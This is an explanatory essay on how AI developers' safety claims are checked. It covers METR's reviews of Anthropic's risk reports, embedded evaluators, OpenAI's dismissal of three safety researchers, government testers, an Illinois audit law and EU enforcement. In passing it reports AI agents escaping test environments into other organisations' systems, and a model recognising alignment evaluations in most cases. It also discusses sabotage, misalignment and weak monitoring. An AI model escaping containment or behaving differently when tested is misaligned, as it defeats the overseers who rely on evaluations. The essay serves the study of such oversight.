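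Reviewers see the full report except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Since July 2026 the company has been able to divide the report among several reviewers, as long as every part goes to at least one of them. Reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, its reasoning is sound and its redactions are justified. They may not reveal confidential information, but are otherwise free to publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them.

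A review can achieve only so much because it may arrive more than a month after the decision it concerns. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before they send it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers get it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

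### METR's reviews

METR has done most of this work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed a trial report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though more analysis would have helped in some places.

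METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed what Anthropic's first Risk Report said about automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but said the report's evidence for it was inadequate. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own later tests of the model and by the lack of any public report, in the months since the model's release, of it automating an important field of research.

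Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse choice of answers, and pointed to its own earlier research on how badly people judge the help they get from AI. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That error matters less than the sample size. If 15 people answer a question and none says yes, the share of all staff who would say yes could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

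$$ 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 18\%. $$

With 16 answers, the limit is 17 per cent. Still, only someone with access to the underlying responses could find a miscount like this. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR wrote a second version of its review to match. In that version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR again found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

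In August, Anthropic's second Risk Report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Misaligned models act on goals their developers did not intend. METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

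That last doubt is the most serious, because a method that would find low risk in any case tells readers very little. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent belief that the risk is high, and that the method reports "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk really is low. If it also reports "low" 80 per cent of the time when the risk is high, then after a "low" report the chance of high risk is

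$$ \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 8.6\%. $$

The report has hardly changed the chance that the risk is high. If the method missed high risk only 10 per cent of the time, the same report would lower that chance to about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion and still find its report unsatisfactory.

### More access and more redactions

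The October review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report. That version still contained examples, missing from the public one, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, so METR had less freedom than formal reviewers would have under the policy. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

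METR's next assessment, published on 5 November, reversed this balance. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for automated research.

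This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR also had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

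METR had learned more but could share less of it with readers. Readers of a household survey can download the data and redo the analysis, but readers of METR's assessment have to trust its judgement on the evidence that mattered most. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, had objected to this kind of arrangement in September, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that a field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine.

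The reviews were also slow. METR published them 67 and 83 days after the August report. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, four days after the November review.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

METR had deeper access in November because Anthropic had begun to treat some METR staff much like employees. Dario Amodei had promised this in September, in an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators continuing access so they could check whether it followed its safety practices and report any incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

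Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture were also evaluating Anthropic, which was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. It also noted that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

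Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees based at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without the company's veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

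The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to stand aside.

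METR has published criticisms of Anthropic in which it found a counting error, rejected the company's evidence and suggested that a threshold had been crossed. These count against the idea that it tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. Yet in May, October and November it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that risk was low. It may have been right, and it has pointed to evidence from outside the reports. But nobody without similar access can check whether it was right, which is a good reason to use several evaluators from different social circles.

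### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Outside evaluators rely heavily on what a company's staff feel free to tell them. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation and published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and that the company's investigation concerned sensitive information that may have reached an outside safety organisation (for example, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026)).

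A week later OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways" with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

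The researchers disagree. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that the company's statements about the case had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

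Neither account settles who is right. A company that lets in outside evaluators still needs rules on what staff may give them, and someone can break such a rule with good intentions. But OpenAI has not said which rule the researchers broke or what they shared, so other employees can't easily tell what they may share. Cautious people will then say less than the rules allow, even if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI kept working with METR, making it one of its embedded assessors in November. What those assessors learn will depend partly on whether staff think it is safe to answer their questions.

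India's suspension of its survey director raises the same difficulty, because in both cases the institution gave a procedural reason and others suspected a different one. But the Indian survey's data had already been published, so the suspension could not prevent their release.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test some models before release. In 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. Both institutes have government funding, specialists in weapons and cybersecurity, and access to classified knowledge that a company might lack. They also run their own tests, which makes them more like the survey teams than METR is when it reviews a report.

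The institutes' access is voluntary, so a company can offer a model late or not at all, and neither institute can block a release. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The British institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

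### Laws that can compel a check

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such state requirement. These developers won't be able to decide that they don't need an outside check, as their own policies allow. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays will have a reason to keep it happy, as accountants do when they audit the companies that hire them.

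The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can also restrict a model's sale in the European Union and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, far more than the maximum fines in California or New York.

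The Commission is only starting to use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. If they are right, the Commission could examine a finished product but have no authority over the research runs in which the incidents happened.

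| Checker | Who collects the data | Access | Who pays | Freedom to publish | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS and UNICEF surveys | National institutes, with outside help | Random samples of homes | Donors and governments | High; household records are public | None; the government must agree |
| Custodian agencies | Governments and survey teams | Official figures and surveys | UN members and donors | High, after consulting the country | None |
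| Panels on women's and children's health | Others | Mostly published data | UN bodies and donors | High | None |
| UK and US institutes | The institutes, by testing models | Models that companies offer | Governments | Limited by confidentiality | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic, with some METR tests | Similar to an employee's | Mainly donations | No veto on conclusions, but redactions | None |
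| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Mostly the developer | Not yet tried | Probably the developer | Not yet tried | The law requires an audit |
| European Commission | The developer, or experts the Commission appoints | Documents, models and source code | The EU | Limited by business secrecy | Fines and market restrictions |

The household surveys have done the most to correct official figures, yet nobody can force a government to host one. They work because the survey teams gather evidence the ministry does not control and let others reanalyse it. None of the AI checkers can do both. The institutes produce their own evidence but keep much of it confidential, while METR depends mainly on Anthropic for evidence and needs its consent to publish the most sensitive parts.

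### Checking the procedure or the conclusion

When Gavi was paying countries for each additional vaccinated child, auditors visited a sample of clinics, recounted the doses in their registers and divided the total by the number the clinics had reported. A country normally needed a ratio of at least 0.8 to qualify for payment. If clinics had reported 1,000 doses and the registers showed 900, the country passed with 0.9, even if nurses had given only 700 and falsely recorded the other 200. The audit only compared reports with the clinics' own records, so checking whether those records were true required a survey of families.

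Similarly, Anthropic's policy requires the company to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Report on time, showed the full version to at least 200 employees and explained its redactions, even if the report was wrong about the risk.

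Procedural checks are still worth having, because some failures are matters of fact. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which led it to reconsider its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. An auditor who regularly sent test questions through every product might have found the gap much sooner, without judging how dangerous the models were.

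The result of a procedural check also depends on whether the auditor holds a company to its own policy or to its separate framework for legal compliance. Nathan Calvin of Encode has complained that Anthropic's legal framework is weaker than its policy and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If the Illinois auditors work from documents like this framework, a company could pass every year without anyone examining the models it uses for its own research.

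METR checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which goes further than a procedural check but doesn't establish whether the conclusion is true. For child mortality, another survey can eventually show whether an estimate was right. The claim that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe is much harder to test, because years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual risk of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. For this reason, Cotra warns that people are discussing auditing in ways the science can't yet support. Companies don't yet make standard claims about loss of control that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.
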